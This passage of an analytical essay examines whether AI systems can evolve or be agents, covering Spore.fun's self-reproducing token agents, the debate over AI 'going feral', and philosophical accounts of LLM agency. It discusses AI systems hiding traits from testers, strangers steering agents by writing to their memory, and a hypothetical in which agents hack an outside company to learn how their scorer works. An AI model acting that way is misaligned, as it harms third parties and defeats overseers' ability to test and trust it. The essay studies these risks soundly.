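Spore.fun comes closer to Avida because its agents do have offspring. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed its agents for four months and interviewed its developers. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on social media and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the token reaches a total value of 500,000 dollars, the agent may reproduce. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself.

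An offspring inherits a file of settings, with random changes. The settings include how often the agent posts and how it words its prompts. The file is a genome in roughly Tierra's sense, although the language model produces most of the agent's behavior and the mutations don't change the model.

The run lasted only five generations. The first agent had two descendants in the second generation, then six, four and one in the next three. By May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with a token worth 1.1 million dollars in total. Hu and Rong accept that the run did not demonstrate open-ended evolution. Thirteen descendants are also too few to show that any inherited setting affected which agents succeeded.

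Luck and fashion may have mattered more than the settings. The tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted speculators almost as soon as they appeared, before the agents had done much. Other traders and their automated programs, known as snipers, watched for new launches and bought the first tokens before anyone else could. Hu and Rong call the response to the snipers an arms race because the launch procedure changed twice within a few months. But the developers seem to have patched the procedure, whereas immunity to parasites in Tierra evolved by mutation and selection.

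The agents run inside sealed hardware that protects their code and the keys to their money even from the owner of the machine. Their memories are much less protected. An agent stores messages from strangers, which influence what it later writes, so people can change its behaviour by talking to it. In Tierra, by contrast, other programs can't write to a living program's memory.

People buy the tokens, and their purchases decide which agents reach the threshold for reproduction, although Phala advertises the system as evolution without human intervention. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that holders of a parent's token vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring.

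| Population | What copies or offspring inherit | What is scarce | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The program's code | Memory and processor time | Ray's rules and the neighbouring programs |
| Hintze's population of 100 | The genome text | Computing and places in the next generation | Whether offspring work, and chance |
| Moltbook | Agents have no offspring, but texts can spread | Attention | Votes for posts, and operators for agents |
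| Spore.fun | A file of settings | Traders' money, which pays for computing | Traders, voters and the fixed threshold |

### Natural selection or domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems that compete in a market meet these conditions, since some succeed and serve as the basis for later ones. Natural selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival and reproduction first, so Hendrycks expected it to produce AI systems that do the same.

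Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many docile dogs. The prediction of selfishness requires *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they count present AI systems as domesticated because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

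A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill. A domesticated system's traits depend on what its breeders want, or at least on what they select for. Users take part in this selection when they keep paying for one product and abandon another. Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce unintended results this way, but they don't regard this as blind evolution.

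Domestication would end if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous. Even then, selection might not be blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own development.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss whether an AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They say this idea risks being circular, because a system with a reason to hide would already be selfish. They know of no good reason to expect hidden selfishness to build up gradually over many generations. But the Avida organisms that stopped replicating in Ofria's test suggest one way concealment could evolve without a motive. A developer who repeatedly discarded systems for showing a trait in tests could similarly favour systems that have the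 trait but don't show it there. This requires inherited variation and many rounds of selection, and the release of a few large models a year provides little of either.

Spore.fun falls between domestication and the feral state. The birth rule runs automatically, so no breeder has to approve each offspring, but an agent still depends on people buying its token. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals without planning to create a breed, and this describes the traders fairly well. They want to make money, but if they put their money into agents that stir up excitement, those agents will have the most offspring. Voting on an offspring's traits, however, is ordinary deliberate breeding.

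The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar line, according to Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. Boudry thinks they overstate how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that where the possible damage is serious or irreversible, uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, so they disagree mainly about how soon to prepare for it.

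Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has become able to evolve. Spore.fun, for example, would be hard to classify with a single yes or no, because it has inheritance, mutation and an automatic rule for births, but too few births for selection to have much effect.

### Goals that come from scoring

Developers also shape a model by scoring its outputs during training and adjusting its weights to raise the score. This doesn't require a population of models to reproduce. The scoring standard comes from outside the model, as it does for organisms in Avida that are rewarded for performing a logic function, and it can influence behaviour in ways the developers don't want.

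Suppose some agents are taking a test of their hacking abilities. They break into an outside company's computers, which nobody asked them to do, to find out how the test's scorer works.

These agents would still be pursuing a derived standard, a score, but by means that the people who set it had not intended. They wouldn't have replaced it with a goal of their own, so disobedience is weak evidence of an intrinsic norm. A system with derived goals is not necessarily safer, since an agent can do as much damage pursuing somebody else's standard as pursuing its own.

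A derived goal might still become an agent's own. A child may practise the piano only because her parents insist, and years later play for herself. Training could likewise leave a model still seeking high scores when nobody cares about them any more, and the designers' present wishes would then no longer explain its behaviour. But the adult pianist also enjoys playing and would be worse off if she had to stop. To say the same of the model, we would need a reason to think that a low score is bad for it, and its tendency to seek high ones isn't such a reason.

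### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply to language models the three conditions of agency that Barandiaran had earlier set out with Di Paolo and Rohde. They conclude that a language model isn't an autonomous agent. It fails the individuality condition because its own activity didn't produce it and doesn't directly affect it, as its weights are the same after a conversation as before. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it isn't the lasting source of its exchanges with the world, since it produces output only in response to a prompt and then stops.

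The strongest answer to these verdicts is that they apply to the model and not to the larger system built around it. Najarro and colleagues suggest that the individual, if there is one, may be spread across the weights, a lasting memory and a set of tools. They describe an experiment called *Agents of Chaos*, in which six agents kept their identities, memories and routines in text files. The agents could edit these files, which the system fed back into their prompts. Such an agent's actions can therefore change its later behavior, even though the weights stay fixed.

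Najarro and colleagues also argue that these agents are free to act or abstain. An agent may ignore a message or start something unprompted, whereas a cell in a simulated grid must update when its rule applies. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could schedule tasks for themselves. This is a good reply on interactional asymmetry, because the agent repeatedly changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings.

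It is a weaker reply on individuality. An agent can edit its memory file, but the file would still exist if the agent did nothing, so editing is not yet self-maintenance in the enactive sense. As with OpenLife's agents, the money a Spore.fun agent earns keeps it running but doesn't rebuild its parts.

The freedom to abstain doesn't establish normativity either, because an agent can choose between options by a standard that it got entirely from its makers. Najarro and colleagues say that an agent's choices don't serve any fixed reward, but training with rewards may have shaped those choices. They also say that we can ask the agent for its reasons, but they warn that models' reports about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete.

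### Soto and Sonnenschein on machines

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) deny agency more broadly. They hold that only cells can have minimal agency, the simplest kind, and that a machine that seems to act for itself expresses the agency of the people who made it. They don't count viruses as agents, because a virus can't do anything without a host cell.

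Soto and Sonnenschein's main argument is about the material organisms are made of. The same software can run on different computers, and a hammer can be made of various substances, but an organism's functions can't be separated from its DNA, proteins and membranes. They infer that agency can't be separated from living material either. The inference is weak as it stands, because even if all known agents consist of cells that depend on particular molecules, it doesn't follow that nothing else could be an agent.

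They also point to a difference in history: a flame can arise spontaneously, while every organism descends from an earlier one. But each of Hintze's models after the first also has a parent, and he can trace the successful ones back to particular mutations. If a history of descent matters to agency, it doesn't separate these models from cells.

Such systems also do things that don't straightforwardly express their makers' agency. Hintze set up populations to adapt, and twelve of them disabled the mutation that adaptation requires, a result nobody chose. But an unintended result isn't automatically the machine's own action, just as a bridge that collapses against its engineers' wishes hasn't decided to collapse.

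Soto and Sonnenschein's objection about self-maintenance is harder to answer. They say that an artificial agent couldn't maintain itself or make its own hardware. Requiring it to make its own hardware seems too strict because, as Hintze argues in defending his replicators, no organism makes everything it depends on. But a cell does replace the parts that carry out its activities, whereas Hintze's models build new models without changing themselves.

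They also ask whether an artificial agent or its creator would judge if the agent's actions had succeeded. In Hintze's population of 100, nobody has to judge whether a model has replicated, because its offspring either work or don't. This partly answers the question, since it shows that one kind of success doesn't depend on a creator's opinion. But it doesn't show that replicating is a success *for the model*. A model that leaves no offspring loses nothing it had, and its file remains unchanged.
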